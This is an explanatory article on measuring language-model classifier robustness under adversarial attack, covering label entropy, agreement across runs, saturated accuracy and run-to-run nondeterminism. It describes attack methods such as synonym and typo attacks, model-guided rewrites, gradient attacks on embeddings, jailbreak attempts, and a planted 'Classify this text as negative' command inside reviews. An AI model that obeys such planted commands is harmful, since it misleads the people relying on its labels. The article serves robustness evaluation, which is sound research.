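# Measuring language model stability under attack with label entropy and agreement across runs when accuracy is uninformative

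## Language models as classifiers, and what an attack on them changes

A large language model predicts how a text continues, piece by piece. Many people now use these models as classifiers, giving them a document and asking which of a few categories it belongs to. The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, which is useful as long as it differs between models. A strong attack on the input text can push every model under test to nearly the same accuracy. Some evaluators then measure how the labels spread over the categories and how often a model repeats its answer across runs.

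Suppose a model sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative", and it labels the review "A slow start, but a gripping and very funny film" positive. Somebody then changes "gripping" to "riveting" and "funny" to "amusing", and the model labels the review negative, though any human reader would see the same opinion in both versions.

Reversals like this are easy to find. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes an MIT group that searched for them in text classifiers and used a language model to check that the altered text kept its meaning. Most of the reversals required changing only one word. In some applications, about 30 words, or 0.1% of the vocabulary, accounted for almost half of them.

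### From a written answer to a predicted label

A language model writes text, so using it as a classifier requires converting that text into a class. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model receives an instruction and the document and answers in ordinary words, and the evaluator's software maps those words to a class. The predicted label is the resulting class, such as "positive", or "B" in a multiple-choice test. A run is one complete query of the model on one input under stated settings. Each run gives one predicted label, or none if the software cannot find one.

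A program that reads labels from a model's output may fail to find one even when the answer is clear to a person. If the model writes "The reviewer clearly enjoyed this", a program that looks for the word "positive" finds nothing. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) treats this step as a function that takes the model's output and returns either an allowed label or a parse failure, which counts as an error. The measured score therefore depends on the function as well as on the model. In the paper, five models sorted 200 news articles into four topics, and a faulty parser deflated the score of one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, by "up to 206%". Because a score can't fall by more than 100%, that figure must be the rise after the repair, which means the score roughly tripled at most.

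*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares ways of reading a model's answer, including one that looks only at the first token, the chunk of text a model emits in one step. Some models split the label "ancient" into "an" and "cient". One of them wrote "ancient" on all 200 queries, but the first-token parser recorded a parse error. A first-token parser can also mistake an ordinary word for an answer. As *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out, an opening "A" may be answer option A or just the first word of a sentence.

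Models that reason at length before answering may name one label early and settle on another, so the parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) searches backwards from the end of the output for the formatted answer. That study excludes invalid outputs from its accuracy figure, whereas Dwivedi and Soni count them as wrong. If a model classifies 150 of 200 reviews correctly and 20 incorrectly, and its output for the other 30 is unreadable, its accuracy is 88% under the first rule and 75% under the second. An attack may well change the number of unreadable answers, so evaluators should report that number alongside accuracy.

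### What makes a change an attack

A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct answer the same. An attack is a perturbation chosen because it makes the model fail. Misspelling "gripping" as "grippng" is a perturbation, and so is the paraphrase "It starts slowly, but the film is gripping and very funny". Either one becomes an attack if someone tries a hundred variants and keeps it because it flips the label, so the text alone may not show whether it is an attack. Replacing "gripping" with "tedious" is neither, because the correct answer may change.

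Attackers can change characters, words or whole sentences. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) note in *S-GBT* that spelling correction can undo some character changes and that sentence-level paraphrases often change the meaning, which is one reason so much of the research concerns synonyms. Attackers also differ in what they can see. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assume in *LBA* that the attacker sees only the predicted label and can make only a limited number of queries, which is roughly the position of an outsider attacking a commercial service.

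Sultana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier method, which used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases, fooled either model at most about 1% of the time. Rewrites guided by the model's own responses fooled GPT-4o between 25% and 97% of the time, depending on the dataset and the variant of the method. Some of these successes are doubtful because the rewrite may have changed the correct label. A language model judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, but when the researchers read the spam rewrites aimed at Llama, they found that many from one variant were short fragments of the original that had still received high similarity scores.

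Well-placed typos can make a language model misclassify a text. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, trained a small classifier on Polish texts, used it to rank the words by importance, misspelled the important ones, and gave the altered texts to larger models. Keyboard typos overturned 35% of Mistral 7B's correct answers on cyberbullying, but only 3% on the sentiment of medical and hotel reviews. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses a milder test in its text experiment, applying a fixed list of surface changes without searching for the damaging ones, and states that this is no substitute for a full attack.

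### Robustness as a worst case

In their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) list resistance to attacks, tolerance of reworded prompts, tolerance of noisy input and consistency of output as separate dimensions of robustness, and warn that improving one can harm another. The first of these, adversarial robustness, is strictly defined as staying correct under the worst perturbation an attacker is allowed to make.

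Bouri and colleagues write the condition for synonym swaps as follows. Let x be a review with correct label y, and let S(x) be the set of all versions the attacker may produce, in which each word either stays or gives way to a synonym from a fixed list. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x).

A single bad version in a trillion breaks the condition. The claim is also meaningless without a stated S(x), because a model that withstands every listed synonym may still fail on a typo.

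A review of ordinary length has too many versions in S(x) to check them all. With 20 replaceable words and four synonyms for each, there are 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) called exact evaluation intractable for this reason. Researchers can sometimes prove a guarantee without trying every version, as Bouri and colleagues do for two older and simpler kinds of neural network. Otherwise, they run an attack. If it succeeds, the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack proves little because a better search might have succeeded.

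Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, provided the attack makes only allowed changes. The bound can be loose. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), BERT, a small language model from 2018, labels 95.1% of clean news articles correctly, but three different attacks reduce this to 82.9%, 81.6% and 73.2%. An evaluator who ran only the weakest attack would have overestimated the model's robustness by almost ten points. The strongest attack also changed more words than the others, so part of the gap probably reflects a broader set of allowed changes.

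A model's worst-case and typical behaviour can differ greatly. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, attacked BERT on film reviews and succeeded about 90% of the time by changing 4.5 words on average. They also drew word swaps at random and found that in about 90% of the neighbourhoods they examined, the model stayed correct with a probability above 0.9. Damaging versions of a review therefore nearly always exist, but they are so rare that random swaps seldom produce one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes an intermediate standard, under which a model has to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. That seems a sensible target when the concern is accidental typos, but it is less reassuring against a deliberate attacker.

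### Counting the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on the unaltered inputs, and accuracy under attack is the share after the attack. The usual measure of harm is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) uses it to compare models on sentiment and two other tasks. The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model first labelled correctly that it labels wrongly after the attack.

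Suppose two models label the same 200 film reviews, and the attacker leaves alone the reviews that a model already gets wrong.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 184 of 200 (92%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 37 points | 74 of 184 (40%) |
| Model B | 140 of 200 (70%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 15 points | 30 of 140 (21%) |

Model B does no better than model A under attack and much worse without one, so it would be odd to prefer B, even though it looks sturdier by both of the right-hand columns. The drop depends partly on how well a model does without an attack.

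Published success rates also depend on the denominator. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) attacked BERT on 100 sentences from film reviews. The model labelled 48 of them correctly, and the attack overturned 45 of those, which left an accuracy of 3%. The paper reports a success rate of 93.75%, or 45 out of 48, but it also contains a second formula that divides by the whole test set, which would give 45%. A bigger problem is that 48% is about what random guessing would score with two labels, so the attack was mostly overturning lucky guesses. The 3% accuracy after the attack is far below chance, which means the model was wrong almost every time rather than confused.

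### Why the same review can get two labels

A model usually doesn't give each text one fixed label, although all of these counts treat it as if it did. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software can either take the most probable token every time or sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. If "positive" has a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, then with sampling about three runs in ten will label our review negative, even though its text is the same in every run.

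Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the probabilities, and a high one reduces them. A 70 to 30 split at temperature 1 becomes about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and 60 to 40 at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Dwivedi and Soni assume this guarantees identical outputs, but some variation can remain in practice. When a model reasons before it answers, each sampled word also affects the words after it, so two runs can diverge early and produce different labels.

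Random variation between runs can inflate the count of successful attacks. Suppose the 70-to-30 model labels the review correctly on its first run, and the attacker then makes a change that has no effect on the probabilities. The next run still has a 30% chance of being wrong, and if it is, the evaluator records a successful attack. An attacker who tries ten such changes, with one run each, has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Distinguishing an attack's effect from random variation requires repeated runs on both the clean and the altered text.

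Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of failure occurred. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, examine an attack that adds a command to each of 200 film reviews, such as "Classify this text as negative" after a positive one. A model recorded as GPT-5 scored 49% with the ordinary labels and 2% when punctuation marks replaced them. Li and Shan list several possible reasons for the low score, including swapped labels, unreadable answers and obedience to the planted command. They cannot tell which was responsible because only the averages remain. High accuracy can also be misleading. One of the small Polish classifiers that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained had 87% accuracy on cyberbullying while giving every message the same label.

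Label entropy measures how widely the predicted labels spread, so it can distinguish a model that keeps answering "negative" from one that gives a mix of labels. Agreement measures how often repeated runs on the same review give the same label, whether or not that label is right.

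## How to tell that accuracy has stopped being informative

Accuracy is saturated when every model under test scores so close to a floor, a ceiling or chance level that the scores cannot rank them. Benchmark researchers usually use the term only for the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest that seems reachable, and found this in 29 of 60 benchmarks. It calls a benchmark stagnant when the models are indistinguishable at a lower score. In either case, an evaluator who has just run an attack cannot use accuracy to rank the models.

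### Floors, ceilings and chance

Suppose an attack leaves one model with 2 correct labels on 200 film reviews and another with 6. The second model survives three times as often, but the gap is only four reviews, and a different sample of reviews could easily reverse it. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found a near-floor of this kind. Golsefid rewrote school arithmetic problems to rest on an impossible premise and gave credit to models that pointed this out. Three models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, all scored 7% or 8%, although they had scored between 89% and 98% on the original problems. (These rewrites change the correct answer, so they aren't perturbations in the strict sense, but the tie is just as uninformative.)

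When models score near the ceiling, the attack is too weak or the test set too easy to tell them apart. If two models keep 198 and 196 of 200 labels correct, their scores show little except that both resisted this attack. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example without an attack, in which Claude Opus and Qwen Plus score 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but differ by more than 20 points on the harder SuperGPQA.

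Chance level is 25% for questions with four equally common answers and 50% for questions with two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the accuracy of TinyLlama, a small open language model, to chance level in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the researchers altered these vectors instead of the text. They compared random noise with two attacks based on the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each number increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method changes every number once in the direction that increases error, and the basic iterative method takes several steps. All three alterations had the same amplitude, 0.01.

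Zhang and colleagues then measured accuracy on six multiple-choice sets. Both gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy to guessing level on the four-option science questions of ARC Challenge (25%), the two-option Winogrande (50%), and OpenBookQA. Random noise lowered accuracy much less. The noise and the one-step attack differed only in direction, so the size of the change can't explain the collapse.

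The attacked model scored no better than random guessing, as the researchers say, but it may not have been guessing. A model that always picks the first option also scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. An attack that steered the model towards wrong answers should have pushed the score below 25%, so the result suggests that the answers were no longer related to the questions. The experiment differs considerably from an ordinary text attack, because the attacker needs access to the model's internals and the altered vectors need not correspond to real words.

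### Inputs kept because they fooled a model

The makers of some attack collections try many alterations and keep only those that fooled a particular model. That model's accuracy on the collection is then 0% by construction, even if the attack works just once in a thousand tries.

*ChartAttack* (2026), a study of misleading charts, reports accuracy before and after such a filter. Before filtering, three models answered 63.4% of questions correctly on clean charts and 53.0% on misleading ones, a drop of about 10 points. The filter kept 17.9% of the 139,095 candidates, and on those, accuracy fell 71 points, from 84.3% to 13.2%. The 13.2% is above zero presumably because the filter used a majority vote, so one of the three models could still be right on an item the other two got wrong.

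Even when a single model did the filtering, rerunning it on the same inputs usually gives an accuracy above zero. Suppose that, after an attack, a model labels 400 of 1,000 reviews correctly in every run, another 400 correctly in half its runs, and the last 200 correctly in none. In a first run, it mislabels the 200 it always gets wrong and about 200 of those it gets right half the time. When the evaluator reruns the model on these roughly 400 reviews, it labels about 100 correctly. Accuracy on them rises from 0% to about 25%, although neither the model nor the text has changed.

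If pᵢ is the probability that the model labels input i correctly, and the runs are independent, the expected accuracy on the rerun is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ),

with both sums over all the inputs before filtering. This is zero only if every pᵢ is 0 or 1. A rerun accuracy well above zero is therefore evidence that the model's labels vary from run to run.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, shows the same effect. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected questions that leading models could already answer, but models still scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on the finished set in early 2025. They attribute the scores above zero to noise in the models' answers, call the low scores "partially by design", and warn against reading small movements near zero as progress.

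Filtering against one model also makes comparisons with other models unfair. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions of a legal test, showed models only the answer options, and filtered the items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% without the questions. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. Someone who compared the two models on attacks selected this way could easily mistake the effect of the selection for a difference in robustness. The safest remedy is to keep every attempted attack, successful or not, and report accuracy on all of them. If only the successful attacks were kept, the evaluator should at least rerun them before reporting anything.

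### Equal accuracy with different answers

Accuracy can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model labels 120 of 200 reviews correctly. An evaluator rewords all 200, and the model now gets 30 of the 120 wrong but 30 of the other 80 right. Accuracy is 60% both times, although 60 labels have changed. With three or more classes, even more labels could change, because a switch from one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy.

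Unlike saturation, which hides differences between models, cancellation hides a change within a single model. It can happen at 60% accuracy, far from any floor, ceiling or chance level. Later sections give measured cases.

To detect cancellation, the evaluator compares scores input by input. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for comparing two models. Subtracting each review's clean score from its score after rewording gives −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. In the example, the 200 differences average zero even though 60 of them are nonzero.

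Many attackers skip the reviews that the model already gets wrong, in which case there are no gains to cancel the losses. Random variation between runs can inflate the count of successful attacks, and it also produces gains and losses. A model that has a 70% chance of being right on each review will switch between right and wrong on 42% of them between two runs of the same text (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so random variation alone might explain the 60 changed labels, which are 30% of the total.

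### Testing for saturation

A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the observed one. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p on n inputs is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For 110 correct labels out of 200, the interval runs from 48% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from coin flipping.

This formula fails at floors and ceilings. With 0 correct out of 200, the interval has zero width, as if the evaluator knew that the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations and found the usual one too narrow more generally. With 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

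(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 0 out of 200 this gives a range from 0% to 1.9%.

Overlapping intervals don't establish that two models are tied, because the test set may simply be too small. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n).

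Here n is the number of inputs and K the number of runs per input. Each σ² is one model's average run-to-run variance, and ω² describes how much the gap between the two models' average scores varies from input to input. With values that Miller considers plausible, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points for 198 inputs with one run each. Ten runs per input reduce it to 7.5 points, but no number of runs would bring it below about 6.6, because more runs leave ω² unchanged. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 inputs even without any run-to-run variation. Several of the attack studies described earlier used only 100 or 200 inputs, so two models that look tied in such a study may well differ by several points.

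To argue that the models are equivalent, an evaluator can decide in advance how large a gap would be negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests and also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise. This comparison is easy to run and worth copying, because a model evaluated twice with sampling can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026).

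Both calculations go wrong if the evaluator treats related inputs as independent. Ten attacked versions of one review carry less information than ten separate reviews. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The index that Akhtar and colleagues use makes the standard error too large, rather than too small, for comparing two models. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating their survey, they replace the number of inputs with its square root by default. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 inputs, this raises the standard error from 0.9 points to 5.3, enough to make clearly different models look tied.

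The last check is to compare a model's accuracy with that of a classifier that always gives the most common label. If 110 of our 200 reviews are negative, answering "negative" every time scores 55%, the same as both models in the earlier table scored under attack. Comparing them with 50% would have overstated their performance. The Polish cyberbullying classifier that gave every message the same label would fail this check.

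A model can also have a strong preference for a label that is not the most common one. The score it would get from its label preferences alone is Σ q(c)π(c), summed over the classes c, where q(c) is the share of its answers that are c and π(c) is the share of correct answers that are c. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, 3.5 points above the much stronger DeepSeek R1. It had answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them. Those answers alone would score about 27% (0.92 × 0.29), which is almost all of the 29.2%. On a smaller set of 400 items, all nine models had seemed to be at chance, and the preference went unnoticed.

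### Changing the attack or the items first

Before replacing accuracy with another measure, an evaluator should try to make it informative again. If every model's accuracy is at the floor, the obvious option is a weaker attack. Suppose an attacker may change a limited number of words in each review, and two models respond as follows.

| Words the attacker may change | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
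| 0 | 92% | 91% |
| 1 | 61% | 85% |
| 2 | 30% | 72% |
| 4 | 7% | 38% |
| 8 | 1% | 2% |

An evaluator who tested only eight-word changes would report a tie, although the models are 42 points apart when two words are changed. Reporting the whole curve is better than picking one attack strength after seeing the results, since the strength with the widest gap will tend to exaggerate the difference. Model D is still vulnerable to an attacker who can change eight words, but the curve shows that it is harder to break, which matters if most attackers are less capable or less patient.

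Golsefid's study applies graded perturbations to 100 school arithmetic problems. A language model wrote altered versions in seven families, including misspellings, irrelevant sentences and contradictory instructions, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks admitted 4,473 of the 5,673 candidates. For most families, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, whatever the generator had been asked for. The collapse point is the lowest level k at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

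collapse point = min{k : acc(k) < 0.8 × acc(0)}.

Averaged over all families, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Phi-4-mini both scored 41% at level 5, having started from 89% and 72%. Their collapse points are quite different. With irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 and Phi-4-mini not at all. With misspellings, Phi-4-mini collapsed at level 2 and GPT-4o-mini not at all. (The study also reports a score called Stability, but this is correctness weighted by the size of the change and has nothing to do with agreement between runs.)

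Because the threshold is relative to each model's starting accuracy, the collapse point can make a weak model look more stable than a strong one. Phi-4-mini has to fall below 58% to collapse, whereas o4-mini, which started at 98%, only has to fall below 78%. On unanswerable questions, Phi-4-mini collapsed at level 5 and o4-mini at level 3. But no model scored above 74% at level 3, so by o4-mini's threshold Phi-4-mini would also have collapsed by level 3. I would therefore want the accuracy curves printed next to any table of collapse points.

 

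An evaluator can also fix the amount of damage and measure how small a change is enough to cause it. For a single review, this might be the fewest word swaps that flip the label. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend the idea to a whole test set. For a chosen error rate r, their measure is

R(r) = the lowest cost of altering the data so that the model's error rate reaches at least r.

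A higher R means a more stable model. Rewording a question counts as a larger change the further its meaning and length move from the original, and making some kinds of question more common than others also counts as a change. The printed formula multiplies by the similarity of the two wordings, which would count close paraphrases as the largest changes, so an implementation would need to use a distance instead. One language model wrote the rewordings, and GPT-4 graded the answers and checked that the rewordings kept the meaning. The search covers only the rewordings that the first model produced, so it may miss a smaller damaging change.

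Liu and colleagues applied the measure to attempts to make models answer 330 forbidden questions. The attempts succeeded 84.2% of the time against Vicuna-13B and 86.4% against ChatGLM2, a gap well within sampling error for that many questions. But a smaller change was enough to bring Vicuna-13B to error rates between 10% and 20%, so it was less stable than ChatGLM2 in that range. The models' ranking shifted with the error rate, so such a result means little unless the evaluator chose the rate beforehand and reports it.

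When accuracy is at its ceiling, the evaluator needs a stronger attack or harder items. Wang and colleagues search for items that a model passes in about half its runs, because these give the most information about its ability. In their statistical model, the information from one run is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so one run on an item the model passes half the time gives about as much information as 25 runs on an item it almost never passes. To keep scores comparable when different models receive different items, they ran nine reference models 40 times on each item and placed all the items on a common difficulty scale.

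Items that a model passes about half the time have been selected to test refusals, instruction following and resistance to flattery, and the same reasoning should hold for attacked reviews. But a model that passes an item half the time is answering it inconsistently, so a test set full of such items will make every model's labels look less stable than they usually are. An evaluator who also wants to measure stability needs a separate, unselected set.

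Sometimes none of these changes helps. The accuracy curves may coincide at every attack strength, or the attack may be a fixed planted command with no strength to vary. Any remaining difference between the models then has to come from the labels, and a single run per input provides too few labels.

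## Setting up the repeated runs

To measure how stable a model's labels are, an evaluator has to collect several labels for each input. What the evaluator can conclude from them depends on what changed between the runs.

### What to repeat

The simplest option is to send the identical prompt again with the same settings. Any change in the label then comes from random sampling or from the machines that run the model. Sampling stability is how consistent the labels are across these repeated runs. Perturbation stability is how consistent the labels are across versions of a prompt that should have the same answer, such as a review and its paraphrases.

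Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, use these two terms by analogy with psychological testing, where researchers may give people the same questionnaire twice or two versions of it. They study models' attitudes to gambling, but their design can be used here too. To test perturbation stability, they wrote 37 rewordings that kept the information the same and 31 that added a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer. They also varied the order of the options and the format of the answer.

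Repeated runs sometimes need a new seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. With sampling on, a second run with the same seed tends to reproduce the same random draws, so ten such runs may provide no more information than one. To measure sampling stability, an evaluator should therefore change the seed for each run or leave it unset.

A new seed can also change more than the sampling. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict who trusts whom in a network. They repeated their main experiments with five seeds, but each run also picked three new worked examples for every prompt, so the results varied with both the examples and the sampling. A separate test isolated sampling stability: they sent identical inputs five times at each temperature and counted the inputs whose outputs varied.

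With an attack, the evaluator also has to choose between rerunning one attacked text and restarting the attacker's search. Rerunning the text measures how reliably it causes an error. Restarting the search produces a new text each time, so it measures how reliably the method finds a text that causes an error. In both cases, the evaluator should exclude the labels that guided the search from the repeated runs, because the attacker kept the text for producing a wrong label.

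For our 200 film reviews, an evaluator might run six versions of every review (the clean text, four paraphrases and one attacked text) ten times each, which makes 12,000 runs per model. The exact model version, instruction, any worked examples, temperature, length limit and parser should stay fixed throughout. The company behind a hosted model may change it at any time, so shuffling the clean and attacked runs together is safer than finishing one set before starting the other.

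### Clean runs as a baseline

The clean reviews need as many runs as the attacked ones, under the same settings, because random variation can be mistaken for the effect of an attack. Suppose a model labels a review correctly in 90% of runs before an attack and in 60% after it. A clean run and an attacked run will then give different labels 42% of the time, but two clean runs will also differ 18% of the time, and two attacked runs 48%. The attack's real effect is the fall from 90% to 60%. Even ten runs of each version would often be too few to show this effect for a single review, because 9 correct out of 10 and 6 out of 10 are compatible with the same underlying rate. A fall of that size would be clear when averaged over 200 reviews.

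Clean and attacked inputs need the same number of runs because some measures rise with that number. A common example is the share of inputs whose label changes at least once. If a model gives a review a different label in 5% of its runs, the chance of seeing a change is 23% with five runs and 64% with 20. Comparing five clean runs with 20 attacked ones could therefore make a harmless edit look destabilising.

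### Why labels vary at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested whether repeated runs at temperature zero are identical. They used five models and eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each, running every question ten times with a fixed seed, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. They counted the questions on which all ten runs gave the same answer and, separately, those on which all ten produced exactly the same text.

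With worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of navigation puzzles but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. It did not write identical text in all ten runs for any mathematics question. Mixtral-8x7B gave the same answer every time on 7% of the mathematics questions.

The 100 mathematics questions also show that a single accuracy figure can hide a lot of variation between runs. GPT-4o answered 44 of them correctly in all ten runs and 88 correctly in at least one, so its answers to 44 questions switched between right and wrong. Only 50 questions got the same answer in every run, so its answers to another six must have switched between different wrong ones. The accuracy of whole runs varied much less, by at most about 15 points on any task, presumably because gains and losses partly cancelled out. These models are old by now, and their figures are weak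 evidence about current ones.

The causes of variation between runs remain, however. Atil and colleagues used all five models through hosted services. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its output became deterministic. This suggests that the variation comes from how services run the models rather than from the models themselves.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change a total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which varies with load, can change the order of addition. Willison (2025) quotes a study by Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation in hosted models to this changing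 load. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the random draws (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Sending requests one at a time doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. This reuse can also alter the arithmetic. Repeating an identical prompt can trigger it, so the first run may differ from all the later ones.

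Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one case, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. Once one token differs, the rest of the output can differ too.

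On one set of mathematics problems, a small reasoning model's outputs diverged on more than 90% of examples in BF16, a common 16-bit format, but on only 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format. The standard deviation of its BF16 accuracy across the 12 combinations was about 9 points on a competition with 30 problems and about 1 point on the larger set. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with sampling, or 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. Rounding has far fewer chances to change the output of a classifier that answers with one word than that of a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

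A label can also be close to changing even when repeated runs are identical. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran small models at temperature zero in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Repeated runs within a format matched exactly, so an evaluator using only one format would have recorded perfect agreement. But the two formats produced different text on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task. For one model, switching formats changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of arithmetic problems.

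Evaluators who run a model themselves can remove the effect of batching. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a Qwen3 model, though generation was considerably slower. *Detent* (2026) reduces the slowdown, taking 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Removing the effect of batching lets evaluators replay an attack exactly, but it also guarantees 100% agreement at temperature zero, whether the model strongly prefers one label or two labels are nearly tied. Evaluators measuring sampling stability should therefore use the temperature at which the model will be deployed.

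### How much labels vary in practice

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. The study put 876 requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds each, which made 70,080 responses. These were plain requests without any attack text. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests that received more than one label in five runs. (Larsen calls this the flip rate, a term that here means a change between the clean and perturbed versions of an input.)

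| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Gemma and Llama look equally stable at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 Llama's labels change on almost twice as many requests as Gemma's. A stability ranking at one temperature may not hold at another. When Larsen pooled all 20 runs, the share of requests whose labels changed ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3. These figures are higher partly because 20 runs give labels more chances to change, and they combine the effects of temperature and seed.

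Most requests nevertheless got the same label nearly every time. Averaged over the models, the most common label accounted for 97.7% of a request's runs at temperature zero and 94.2% at temperature 1. In a closer look at Llama, the unstable cases were mostly requests for copyrighted text. On 89% of the 112 copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. The boundary between refusing and complying is unclear for these requests, since a model may quote a little of the text or summarise it.

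Some of the variation came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama, this happened on one request out of 643. An evaluator can avoid this problem by judging each distinct response once and reusing the label. This doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors, which can also affect the results. With a different judge, the share of Llama's requests that got more than one label over 20 runs was 32% instead of 27.3%.

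Two models can be almost equally accurate but differ in stability. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a student would score above the cutoff on a depression questionnaire, based on the student's results on other questionnaires. They ran GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash ten times on each of 2,258 students, at a temperature of 0.1. Accuracy was 77.4% for GPT and 77.5% for Gemini, but GPT's ten labels were inconsistent for 532 students (23.6%) and Gemini's for 34 (1.5%).

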